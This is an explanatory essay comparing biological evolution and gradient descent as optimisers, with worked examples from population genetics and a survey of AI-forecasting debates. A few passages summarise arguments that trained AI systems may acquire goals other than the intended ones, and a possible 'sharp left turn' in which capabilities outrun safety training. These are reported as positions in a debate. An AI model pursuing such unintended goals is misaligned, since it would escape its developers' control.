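# Biological evolution and gradient descent as optimisers: evaluations, population size, generations and sex

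## Two search procedures and how their work is counted

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common in a population. Gradient descent is the algorithm that trains almost all modern neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers (the parameters). It calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the program's error, then adjusts them all to reduce that error. Both are search procedures that reach complicated designs through many small changes, each building on the last, and neither requires anyone to understand the finished product.

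Computer scientists have borrowed ideas from natural selection since the 1950s, but evolutionary computation and evolutionary biology developed largely separately, as the conference paper *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* points out. Biologists usually report change per generation, while engineers usually report arithmetic operations or hours on a chip, and this difference accounts for some of the disagreement over which procedure is more efficient.

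### One generation of natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) restates them. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents.

Each bird in a population of finches carries a genotype, which is the DNA it inherited plus a few new copying errors, or mutations. The genotype grows into a body, and the bird's whole life is one *evaluation*, or test, of that genotype. The result is the number of surviving offspring. The *fitness* of a genotype is the expected number, because birds with identical DNA can leave different numbers of offspring by luck. The young inherit their parents' genes and form the next *generation*. Generations can't run in parallel, because a bird has to grow up before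 it can breed.

The arithmetic for two competing variants is short. If long-beaked birds make up a fraction p of the population and have a fitness advantage s, one generation changes p by

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

With a 1% advantage, a variant at 50% moves to about 50.25%. A rare one, at 0.1%, creeps up to 0.101%.

That formula leaves out luck, which matters a great deal for new mutations. The textbook chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021) considers a mutation that exists in one copy. If the mutation gives no advantage, the chance that none of the next generation's newborns carries it is about 37%. A 10% advantage, which is enormous by natural standards, only lowers this to 33%. This kind of random change, which happens because populations are finite, is called *genetic drift*. A mutation with a 1% advantage has at best about a 2% chance of ever spreading to the whole population.

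Gene frequencies in real populations drift more than they would if head count were all that mattered. Some individuals have far more offspring than others, numbers crash and recover, and a good mutation can be lost because it sits on a chromosome next to bad ones. Geneticists therefore use the *effective population size* (Ne), the size of an idealised population whose gene frequencies would fluctuate as much as the real one's. Estimates range from about 10⁴ in some vertebrates to about 10⁹ for the highest bacterial values, even though an average bacterial species has about 10²¹ members. Selection can't reliably favour a mutation whose effect on fitness is smaller than about 1/(4Ne). A species runs as many evaluations as it has members, but how faithfully the results carry over into the next generation depends on Ne.

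Sexual species also have *recombination*, which shuffles two parents' genes into one offspring genome, so that good mutations from different birds can end up in the same chick. Programmers who imitate this in software call it crossover. In asexual species, good mutations that arise in different lineages can only compete, which biologists call *clonal interference*.

### One step of gradient descent

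Engineers measure a network's error with a single number, the *loss*. In the forward pass, the network processes a small random batch of examples and the program computes the loss, which counts as one evaluation. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the network, applying the chain rule of calculus to every operation, to compute the *gradient*, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Finally, the program updates the parameters using θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the list of parameters, g is the gradient and η is a small step size. The slopes are noisy because each batch is only a sample of the data, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

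Gradient descent is practical because one backward pass computes the whole gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation, however many parameters the model has. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, explain that the computation required by *backpropagation*, the standard procedure for the backward pass, scales roughly with that of the forward pass. Changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the network to measure each effect would take a billion extra evaluations per update for a model with a billion parameters.

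*First-order* methods use slopes, and *zeroth-order* methods use only scores. Natural selection is zeroth-order, at least for any single organism, though a population might still climb a slope that no individual measured. A finch's death doesn't show which stretch of its DNA was at fault, and reading the DNA doesn't settle it either. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* notes that observing the traits of a very large number of genotypes doesn't reveal which sites cause the differences or how they interact. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which part deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. Backpropagation solves this problem for small changes to a network, while selection does so only statistically, over many carriers of the same gene.

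Software has its own zeroth-order methods. Genetic algorithms stay fairly close to biology, with a population of candidate solutions that mutate and cross over. *Evolution strategies* (ES) resemble biology less than their name suggests. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. The algorithm makes N copies of one set of parameters and adds different random noise to each. It scores every copy, rescales the scores to average zero, and multiplies each copy's noise by its score. It then moves the original parameters in the direction of the average of these products, discards the copies, and repeats. The copies form no lineages, and bad copies contribute as well as good ones, because their negative scores move the original away from their noise.

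Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the ES update approaches the true gradient as the noise shrinks. But this holds for the average over infinitely many copies. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) report in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that with a fixed number of copies, the squared error of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of parameters. It is therefore a bit surprising that Qiu and colleagues could fine-tune language models with billions of parameters using only 30 copies per step.

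### A panel of 1,000 switches

Picture a panel with 1,000 on/off switches, a hidden correct pattern, and a display that shows how many switches are right but not which ones. Computer scientists call this problem OneMax. (In their version the correct pattern is all ones, which makes no difference to a procedure that can't exploit the fact.)

Blind guessing is hopeless because there are about 10³⁰¹ patterns. Selection does far better because it keeps partial successes. Arthur illustrates this with an old thought experiment about a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. At one guess per second, blind search would take about 10²⁵ years and cumulative search about ten minutes. But the lock makes the search easier than evolution's, because it holds each letter in place as soon as that letter is right, and no organism gets letter-by-letter feedback. A lock that displayed only a single total for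 all the letters would be closer to nature.

The simplest selection-like procedure for the panel keeps one current pattern. It copies the pattern, flips each switch in the copy with probability 1/1,000, and keeps the copy if its score is no lower. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, calculated that for n switches this takes close to e·n·ln n − 1.89n evaluations on average, or about 16,900 for n = 1,000. Early on, with half the switches wrong, roughly one copy in four is an improvement. At the end, a copy has to flip the one remaining wrong switch and leave the other 999 alone, which happens about once in 2,700 tries, so that last switch takes around a sixth of the run.

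Having only a score explains just part of this slowness. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) describes a procedure that uses nothing but scores and needs at most 1,001 evaluations. It essentially goes along the panel testing one switch at a time. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives a lower bound of about 6,650 evaluations for any procedure that mutates a single parent and treats all switches and settings alike. Natural mutations don't occur in order along the genome, and nothing records which sites have already mutated. So selection on the panel is slow both because it tests switches at random and because each score gives little information.

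Gradient descent can't run on this panel, because a switch has no positions in between and so no slope, so we replace the switches with dials. Dial i has a setting xᵢ and a hidden correct setting tᵢ, and the loss is the sum of all the (xᵢ − tᵢ)². The forward pass still gives one number, while the backward pass gives 1,000, one for each dial. The number for dial i is 2(xᵢ − tᵢ), which contains both the direction of the error and its size. With a step size of 0.5, a single update moves every dial exactly to its correct setting. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after 20 updates about 1% is left.

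This flatters gradient descent. In a real network the slopes hold only near the current settings, and training takes many thousands of updates.

The panel also makes selection look too effective, because each switch counts independently of the others. Genes often interact, so that the effect of one variant depends on which others are present. This is called *epistasis*. Arthur illustrates something similar with word ladders. To get from HEAD to TAIL by changing one letter at a time, with a real word at every step, one can't begin by changing H to T, because TEAD isn't a word. Once HEAD has become HEAL, the same change works, because TEAL is a word.

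If the display counted only the unbroken run of correct switches from the left end, the mutate-and-keep procedure would need around 860,000 evaluations instead of 16,900. Gradient descent would also lose much of its advantage. The natural smooth version of this rule multiplies the settings together, so when every dial is at zero or one, the first wrong dial is the only wrong dial with a nonzero slope.

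### Five meanings of "efficient"

The simplest measure of a search procedure's work is the number of evaluations. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* measures work this way, adding up all the individuals over all generations, on the grounds that raising an organism or running a program takes the most resources. The number of serial steps is a separate measure. Each step is a round that must finish before the next can start, which is a generation in evolution and an update in gradient descent. If ten thousand finches hatch in one season, that counts as ten thousand evaluations but only one serial step.

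Engineers measure computation in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication). This count is well defined for a computer, but for a finch it depends on whether we count the firing of its neurons or all the chemistry in its body. The two totals will differ by many orders of magnitude.

For the panel these three come out as follows.

| Procedure | Evaluations | Serial steps | Arithmetic operations (rough) |
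|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 10³⁰¹ | 1, with enough panels | 10³⁰⁴ |
| Mutate one copy, keep it if no worse | 16,900 | 16,900 | 17 million |
| Test each switch separately | 1,001 | 1, with 1,001 panels | 1 million |
| Gradient descent on dials (step size 0.5) | 1, plus a backward pass | 1 | a few thousand |

By serial steps alone, blind guessing ties with gradient descent, which is a good reason not to go by serial steps alone.

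Bits gained measure how much of the answer the search has found, in yes/no choices. The switch panel has 1,000 bits to find, and mutate-and-keep gains about 0.06 bits per evaluation on average. Writers on evolution tend to quote bits per generation instead. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, repeats a 1995 estimate that selection typically adds a small fraction of a bit per generation to any one part of an organism's design. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the maximum for a mammalian gene pool at 1 bit per generation. The panel's 0.06 bits per evaluation is directly comparable to bits per life rather than bits per generation, because a generation can contain a thousand animals or a billion.

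That leaves elapsed time, which depends on how quickly a generation or an update goes by and on how much can happen at once.

The ranking of the two methods depends on the unit used to count their work. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with ES, using a population of 1,048,576 and only 16 text sequences per update. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A comparison model trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per update reached 3.58, but ES used about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics chip). The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different architectures and the backpropagation model used plain SGD, which few people would pick for a model of its type. A stronger baseline might well have matched the loss ES reached, and would probably still have used much less computation.

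Even within ES, a comparison between methods can depend on whether we count directions or evaluations. The method of Sarkar and colleagues scores each random direction twice, once forwards and once backwards. Kaya and Hashemi score it once and use the rest of the population as the baseline. This barely improves the estimate for the same number of directions, but it halves the squared error for the same number of evaluations.

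ES can outperform a method that uses backpropagation when both run for the same amount of time. Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger model on an arithmetic puzzle, comparing ES with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that relies on backpropagation. With the same hardware and running time, the model trained with ES solved 35% of the puzzles and the one trained with GRPO solved 23%. ES made fewer updates, 618 against 915, but it could generate 1,024 answers at a time, against 64 for GRPO, because it didn't need memory for a backward pass. If every update used a full batch, ES evaluated about 630,000 answers, more than ten times the roughly 59,000 evaluated with GRPO.

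## Four views of how the two compare

People who compare natural selection with gradient descent usually want to estimate how much computation human-level AI will take, or to predict what kind of mind training is likely to produce. They hold four broad views, and a writer can hold more than one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, thinks selection is by far the weaker optimiser, but he still relies on its similarity to gradient descent when he argues about what goals AI systems will have.

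### A weak optimiser with a lot of time

Yudkowsky made his best-known case in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), where he counted deaths to reach a ceiling of one bit per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them breed, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits. The one bit he allowed mammals has to cover every variant in the gene pool. A mutation with a 1% advantage will often lose out because its carriers lack some other mutation with a 50% advantage. Most selection also goes on removing new copying errors, which leaves little for improvements.

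He then calculated that selection could maintain only about 100 million meaningful DNA bases, or 25 megabytes. But Yudkowsky found a rival argument by the physicist David MacKay uncomfortably persuasive, so he tested it with a small simulation of a sexual population, and the results didn't match his own formula. Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information the population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, all three billion bases of the human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept the wider claim of a speed limit, which he now bases on the observation that species don't appear to gain thousands of bits per generation rather than on a proof.

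Worden still defends a mathematical limit but admits that the 1995 derivation wasn't rigorous. He thinks the design of the brain can gain less than one bit per generation, because selection must also act on the immune system and everything else. Two million years is about 100,000 human generations of 20 years each, so the limit would allow at most 100,000 bits of new brain design over that time, or about 12 kilobytes. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little design information that other mammals lack.

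Yudkowsky later put more weight on the size of the genome. In a chatroom conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander (*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*), he supposed that 90% of the genome's 750 megabytes is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain. If both guesses are right, 7.5 megabytes are left to specify an organ with 100 trillion synapses. He added that even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a population and become a reliable base for other mutations.

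In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the comparison in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that selection on our ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent gets a slope for every parameter from each batch of text. They say a model can therefore learn more from a thousand batches than selection writes into genes in a thousand generations. In a footnote they concede that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent does, because it tries out alternative ways for genes to build an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed framework of network operations.

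If this view is right, an estimate of the computation evolution used is a generous upper bound on what engineers will need. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, lists rerunning natural selection on an enormous amount of computing power among the proposed routes to AI. That would be very wasteful when gradients are available.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a small genome strongly favours simple solutions. Genes that make an animal a genuine friend are simpler than genes that encode a complete guide to faking friendship, so selection sometimes produced real friendship. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it depends less on simple solutions. They also made a "wild guess" that models of 2024 such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, because training could pack in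 so many of them. Llama 3.1 405B can perform only about 500 steps in sequence for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. By August 2025 they found the newest models less shallow, so the guess is a poor guide to current systems.

### Sex, numbers and a free environment

MacKay argued in 1999 that sex lets a population gain information much faster. In his model, a population that only mutates gains at most about one bit per generation, much as Yudkowsky said. A population that recombines gains roughly the square root of the genome's size, which Worden works out as up to 10,000 bits per generation for humans. The model assumes that the effects of different genes on fitness roughly add up. Worden calls this assumption absurd, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes to work. He wrote this rebuttal in 2022, six years after MacKay died, and invited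 anyone who wished to defend the model to debate it.

The evolutionary theorist Adi Livnat and the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou also think that much of evolution's success is due to sex, but they start from the number of generations. In *Sex as an Algorithm* (2016), they estimate that there have been about 10¹² since life began 3.5 billion years ago, as most of our ancestors can't have lived much longer than a day. A phone's processor performs more steps than that in an hour. Yudkowsky treats this long history as evolution's great advantage, whereas Livnat and Papadimitriou find it surprising that so few steps produced vision, locomotion and reasoning. But these trillion generations are only the serial steps, and the same number with a tiny population would have been a very different search.

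Livnat and Papadimitriou claim that sex lets selection test a gene variant against many genetic backgrounds, whereas an asexual lineage tests it against only a few. Selection then favours variants that do reasonably well in many combinations over those that do very well in just one. They describe the result as a "good population", as opposed to a few outstanding individuals. Engineers usually want one outstanding solution, and Livnat and Papadimitriou suspect that this is why genetic algorithms tend to do worse than simpler search methods. If they are right, crossover's disappointing record in software is weak evidence of how useful recombination is in nature. Engineers might still want recombination where a solution has to be robust, or where the objective is uncertain or likely to change.

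Ajeya Cotra's influential report on AI timelines includes an "evolutionary anchor", an estimate that our ancestors' nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. The anchor assumes that our architectures and training algorithms will be about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. The forecaster Nuño Sempere takes it more seriously as an upper bound, because he thinks literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, he objects that the estimate counts the neurons' computation but leaves out the environment that stimulated them. A computer would also have to simulate that environment, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board.

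*Evolution is dumb and slow right* makes a broader version of the same complaint. Its author had heard from friends in technical AI safety that evolution is a dumb and slow algorithm. The author accepted that this is true of genetic algorithms in a computer, but replied that evolution itself is a physical process and isn't confined to the code a machine runs.

This makes the evolutionary estimate a less reassuring upper bound for forecasting. Sempere suggested only a small adjustment, moving AI timelines later by something like 0.1% for people who already track many considerations and give the estimate little weight, and 10% for people who had relied on it more. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the argument, pointed out that its effect depends on how much computation the simulated world needs. An extra 10% would be negligible given the model's precision, while a factor of 10¹⁰ would severely undermine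 the estimate. Yagudin also expects AI to need less computation than evolution did. Sempere broadly agreed with these points.

Sempere's argument is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's. If the environment takes a lot of compute to simulate, so does rerunning evolution, but that doesn't make selection a better optimiser. Only the claims about sex, and perhaps those about population size, are reasons to think selection is better.

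### The same kind of process

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, thinks the resemblance between evolution and gradient descent matters more than any difference in speed, since both proceed locally and with little or no foresight. Sourbut has argued that a simplified form of natural selection moves, on average, in exactly the direction of the fitness gradient, but acknowledges that none of the simplifications is wholly true in nature. One of them is that the standard of fitness is fixed, whereas real organisms compete with others that are also evolving. Sourbut compares this competition to self-play, in which a program trains against versions of itself.

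Biologists reached similar descriptions much earlier. In 1937, as Livnat and Papadimitriou recount, the geneticist Sewall Wright pointed out that the frequency of a gene variant changes in the direction that raises the population's average fitness. Quantitative geneticists, who study traits such as height that depend on many genes, routinely describe selection on several traits at once as a list of slopes called the selection gradient. In *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, Frank (2009) argues that Fisher information is the natural measure of what a population captures about its environment through selection. Fisher information is a statistical measure of how much one can learn about an unknown quantity from a set of observations.

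A sceptic could accept all of these claims about populations and still say that the two procedures share only small steps and some randomness.

If the likeness goes deeper than that, knowledge about one process should apply to the other. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists some possible examples. One is that evolutionary arms races are very common, and people who attack neural networks with specially constructed inputs usually beat the people defending them. More tentatively, it compares the evolution of brains to the way language models learn from examples in their input, since in both cases one learning process produced another. Researchers already knew about both features of neural networks, so these examples test the analogy only weakly. A prediction about something nobody had yet looked for would be a stronger test.

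The most contested inference is about goals. Evolution selected humans purely for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI system towards a goal won't reliably produce a system that wants that goal. This is consistent with their view that gradient descent learns far faster than evolution, because the argument depends only on both procedures blindly adjusting internal parameters until the outward behaviour meets some requirement.

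*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares training for a particular task with selective breeding instead. This seems closer to what AI developers do, since a breeder chooses the trait and can change course when the offspring turn out badly. But breeders, like developers, select on what they can see, so the comparison weakens the book's argument but doesn't refute it.

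### Evolution as the programmer

CuriousApe11 (2023) asked in an online question, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, why people compare these two procedures at all. Selection shaped the brain's architecture, its initial wiring and the rules by which its synapses change. For a neural network, engineers choose the architecture, the starting parameters and the learning rule, which is gradient descent. On this account, the natural counterpart of gradient descent is whatever learning rule operates inside a brain.

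Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that this was basically right. He had argued for it at length in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). He matches the genome with the code that builds and trains a model, evolution with the engineers who write that code, a lifetime's learning with the training run, and an adult's way of thinking with the trained model.

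Byrnes thinks people will write AGI's central learning algorithm themselves, as they wrote all the well-known ones. He was arguing against a forecast in which an automated search designs AGI more or less from scratch and nobody understands the result. Automated design, he argues, suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on a few general principles.

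He also expects AGI to keep updating itself as it works on a problem, the way a person does. He later conceded in a note that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might count as a learning algorithm discovered by training, but he doubted that it was the right type for AGI. Models that keep their parameters fixed while they work have become much more capable since then, so his expectation of constant updating is the part of the forecast most open to doubt.

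In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope calculates that a brain making only two updates per second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Pope also thinks each of the brain's updates probably accumulates more information than one of evolution's. For most of history, nearly all of what a person learned was lost when they died, until people began to pass some of it on through culture.

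The "sharp left turn" of the title is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with. People who expect one often point to how abruptly humans overtook other animals. Pope attributes that jump to culture, which let people pass on learning that had previously been lost with each generation. AI training has no comparable loss to fix, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump there.

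Opponents of this view think that evolution supplied much more than a learner. Byrnes names the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give less importance to learning within a lifetime, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to them than to himself. Yudkowsky uses the 7.5 megabytes of brain wiring to explain why no amount of gradient descent on a large network will produce something like an evolved human. In the comments on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Byrnes replied that the 7.5 megabytes probably contain learning algorithms, network layouts, settings and a reward function, along with miscellaneous items such as heartbeat regulation. AI engineers already write most of these things by hand.

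The same comments include a small experiment on the disagreement. People are much better at checking the rule "if you are drinking alcohol, you must be over 18" than at checking one of the same form about numbers and colours on cards. Yudkowsky, following the conventional explanation, takes this as evidence of an inborn mechanism for detecting cheats. One commenter gave the abstract version to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, which failed all ten times. When the commenter rewrote the puzzle to be about hands on hot stoves, the model succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

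The model had no built-in cheat detector, and touching a stove isn't cheating, so the result suggests that familiarity alone can produce this pattern. However, the model had learned from human-written text, so it may have picked up a human quirk whose origin is innate.

If Byrnes and Pope are right, the total computation of evolution corresponds to the work of inventing the algorithms and is a very poor guide to the size of a training run. The computation one brain does in a lifetime would be a better comparison. Charlie Steiner, who also answered CuriousApe11, added that future AI systems may do a lot of meta-learning, in which one learning process shapes another, and that evolution would then become a better analogy than human learning.

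### Where the answers differ

Behind these views are disagreements about biology, mathematics and computing that evidence could at least narrow:

1. Does natural selection follow a gradient, and does it still do so when mutations are large and competitors are evolving too? Sourbut's comparison depends on this.
2. How much does one evaluation reveal to each optimiser? Yudkowsky needs the difference to be very large.
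3. How far can a huge population make up for poor information from each life, and how much do a trillion generations add?
4. Does sex speed up adaptation a little, or by the factor of thousands that MacKay's model implies?
5. Is recombination a good search algorithm in its own right, and if so, why has software gained so little from it?
6. How much computation did evolution use, and how much would a simulated environment add to the bill?
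7. Does evolution correspond to training, or to the engineers who design the learner? The answer depends partly on how much of an adult's mind the genome specifies.
8. Do brains learn by something close to gradient descent? Byrnes's matching of a lifetime with a training run would be tighter if they do, whereas Yudkowsky told Alexander that brains learn faster than either evolution or gradient descent.

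## Whether natural selection follows a gradient

Comparing finches with different beaks within a population can reveal the slope of a fitness curve, which no single organism can measure. Breeders and geneticists have long used such comparisons to predict how a trait will change. Their formulas have the same form as a step of gradient ascent, which is gradient descent reversed so that it raises a score instead of lowering an error.

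### From the breeder's equation to a slope

The *breeder's equation* predicts how far the average of a trait will shift in one generation:

Δz̄ = (V_A / V_P) S.

Here z̄ is the trait's average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring. S, the selection differential, is the average among the animals that breed minus the average in the whole population. V_P is the total variance of the trait. V_A is the additive genetic variance, the part due to genes whose effects add up, which parents pass on reliably. The ratio V_A/V_P is the heritability.

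Suppose finches' beaks average 10 mm with a variance of 1 mm², and a drought kills mostly short-beaked birds, so that the survivors average 10.5 mm. If the heritability is 0.6, their young will average 10.3 mm. The other 0.2 mm of the survivors' extra length came from food, luck and gene combinations that reproduction breaks up.

Sewall Wright's gradient formula reaches the same answer from the shape of the fitness curve:

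Δz̄ = V_A × ∂ ln W̄ / ∂z̄.

W̄ is the population's mean fitness, so the last term is the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness against average beak length. When the trait has a bell-shaped distribution, this slope equals S divided by V_P. For the finches it is 0.5 per millimetre, and 0.6 × 0.5 again gives 0.3 mm.

Gene frequencies follow the same rule. If a variant has frequency p and advantage s, mean fitness is 1 + sp, and the change in p per generation is exactly p(1 − p) times the slope of ln(1 + sp). The slope is almost the same for a variant at 0.1% as for one at 50%. But p(1 − p), which measures how much the population varies, is about 250 times smaller for the rare variant, so its frequency changes about 250 times more slowly.

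When selection changes the average of a trait, the change equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. For example, if long-beaked birds leave more young, the average beak gets longer. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives the many-trait version of Wright's formula from this fact. The fitness curve is nearly straight over the narrow range that one population covers, so the covariance is approximately the slope times the variance. Evolution strategies likewise compute their direction from the covariance between noise and score.

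This is the slope of the population's mean fitness, which can differ from the slope for an individual bird. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* points out that Wright used both the mean fitness and individual fitness landscapes without distinguishing them. Mean fitness is a smoothed version of individual fitness, so a population with enough genetic variance may have a clear path uphill where a single lineage taking tiny steps would meet a valley.

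### Two traits at once

Russell Lande extended the formula to many traits in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Now z̄ is a list of trait averages, and β, the selection gradient, is a list of slopes of log mean fitness, one for each trait. G is the additive genetic covariance matrix, whose diagonal entries are the V_A of each trait. Its other entries measure how far the genes that raise one trait also raise or lower another. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* calls this the key theoretical tool for studying how traits evolve.

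Suppose beak length and wing length each have a genetic variance of 0.5, in suitable units, and a genetic covariance of −0.3, because some genes that lengthen the beak also shorten the wing. Selection favours longer beaks (slope 0.3) and, more weakly, longer wings (slope 0.1). Then:

- beak: 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.12
- wing: 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.04

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses Lande's equation to separate direct from indirect responses to selection. The same distinction explains why the finches' wings get shorter even though selection favours longer ones. Selection on wings directly lengthens them by 0.05, but selection on beaks indirectly shortens wings by 0.09.

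The steepest direction uphill is three units of beak for every unit of wing. The population moves at about 37° to that direction, but log mean fitness still rises by about 0.032, compared with 0.040 for an equally long step straight uphill. In general, as long as the slopes stay the same, the gain is βᵀGβ, which is a variance and so can't be negative.

A population can get stuck on a slope, though. If the covariance were −0.5, every gene that lengthened the beak would shorten the wing by the same amount. Selection that favoured both traits equally would then change neither, because the population would have no variation in the direction that selection favoured.

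*A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* measures genetic constraint in wild red deer by comparing the predicted response to selection with the direction in which fitness rises fastest. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* recounts Dolph Schluter's suggestion, from work on three-spined sticklebacks, that populations in the early stages of diversifying tend to move along the axis on which they have the most genetic variation. If so, a forecast based on the fitness slope alone would give the wrong direction.

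### The natural gradient

Which direction is steepest depends on how we measure distance. If we measured the finches' wings in units half the size, the slope for wings would halve. Plain gradient ascent would then change wing length by half as many units, each half as long, so the wings would lengthen by only a quarter as much. Lande's equation doesn't have this problem, because the entries of G change with the units and cancel the effect.

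The *natural gradient* gives machine-learning researchers the same independence. It uses Fisher information to measure a step by how much it changes a probability distribution. Moving a population's average beak size by 1 mm is a short step if beak sizes already vary widely, because the distribution hardly changes, but a long step if the beaks are almost identical.

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, explain why selection follows the natural gradient. They start with an infinite population and leave out mutation and drift. Each variant i has frequency pᵢ and growth rate fᵢ, and F is the average growth rate:

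dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F).

A variant spreads if it grows faster than average. The replicator equation describes this, and it can be rewritten as the natural gradient of F with respect to the variants' frequencies, as *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) also noted. If the traits are normally distributed, the average trait changes at the rate Σ∇F, where Σ is the population's covariance matrix and ∇F is the gradient of F. This is again Lande's equation, for organisms whose traits are fully heritable. The finches whose wings shrank were therefore following the steepest path, with distance measured by their genetic variation.

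Otwinowski and LaMont also find a link to Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a hill to jump towards its top. When selection has acted for a time t on a smooth, rounded peak, the average has moved by

(Σ₀⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹ ∇f,

where Σ₀ is the starting covariance, C is the curvature and ∇f is the slope at the starting point. For short times this is close to an ordinary natural-gradient step. For long times it approaches C⁻¹∇f, a full Newton step. Engineers rarely compute C for a large network, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Selection gets the benefit of C without anyone calculating it, but it uses up the variation as it goes. In a finite population a handful of variants soon take over, and the formula stops working.

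Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, covers many more methods with one formula, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The change in the parameters is a force f (usually a slope), rescaled by a matrix M, plus a bias b and noise ξ. Natural selection, Newton's method, SGD and Adam (a widely used refinement of SGD) all fit it. But Frank derives the formula from an identity about changes in averages and says it isn't an empirical hypothesis. Since almost any learning algorithm fits the formula, selection fitting it is weak evidence that selection resembles SGD in particular.

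### Sourbut's proof

Oliver Sourbut's argument starts with a single parent instead of a large, varied population. The parent splits into a clone and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and a fixed function scores every genome. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and a higher-scoring mutant is more likely to become the next parent.

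The proof relies on every possible mutation having an equally likely mirror image, of the same size but in the opposite direction. If the mutations are tiny, one of the pair raises the score by as much as the other lowers it. Suppose the uphill mutation beats the clone 51% of the time and the downhill one 49%. Most of the movement cancels, but on average the lineage moves uphill by 1% of the mutation's length. Sideways movements cancel completely when averaged over all directions, so as the mutations shrink towards zero, the average step points exactly along the gradient.

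Any one step can go almost anywhere, and a lineage needs a great many trials before the average shows.

The argument extends to a whole population if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to everybody or dies out before the next arises. The chance of spreading to everybody then replaces the chance of beating the clone. Otwinowski and LaMont derive a similar result from a standard population-genetics model. The expected step in their model is Σₘ∇f, where Σₘ is the covariance matrix of the mutations. If mutations are more common or larger in some directions than others, the path bends towards those directions, much as G bends it in Lande's equation. Sourbut anticipated this and described the result as a biased form of SGD.

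Sourbut also sketched a version with recombination, in which many mutations spread at once. Each contributes its own small uphill step, provided that the population mixes thoroughly and no mutation changes the effect of another. Leaving out these interactions (epistasis) matters because, as Otwinowski and LaMont note, genes that interact don't become fully shuffled, and most fitness landscapes involve interactions.

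### Is "equivalent" the right word?

Sourbut called the two procedures mathematically equivalent under these assumptions. A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the noise and the step size don't match those of SGD, and that the model's single line of descent is very different from a real population.

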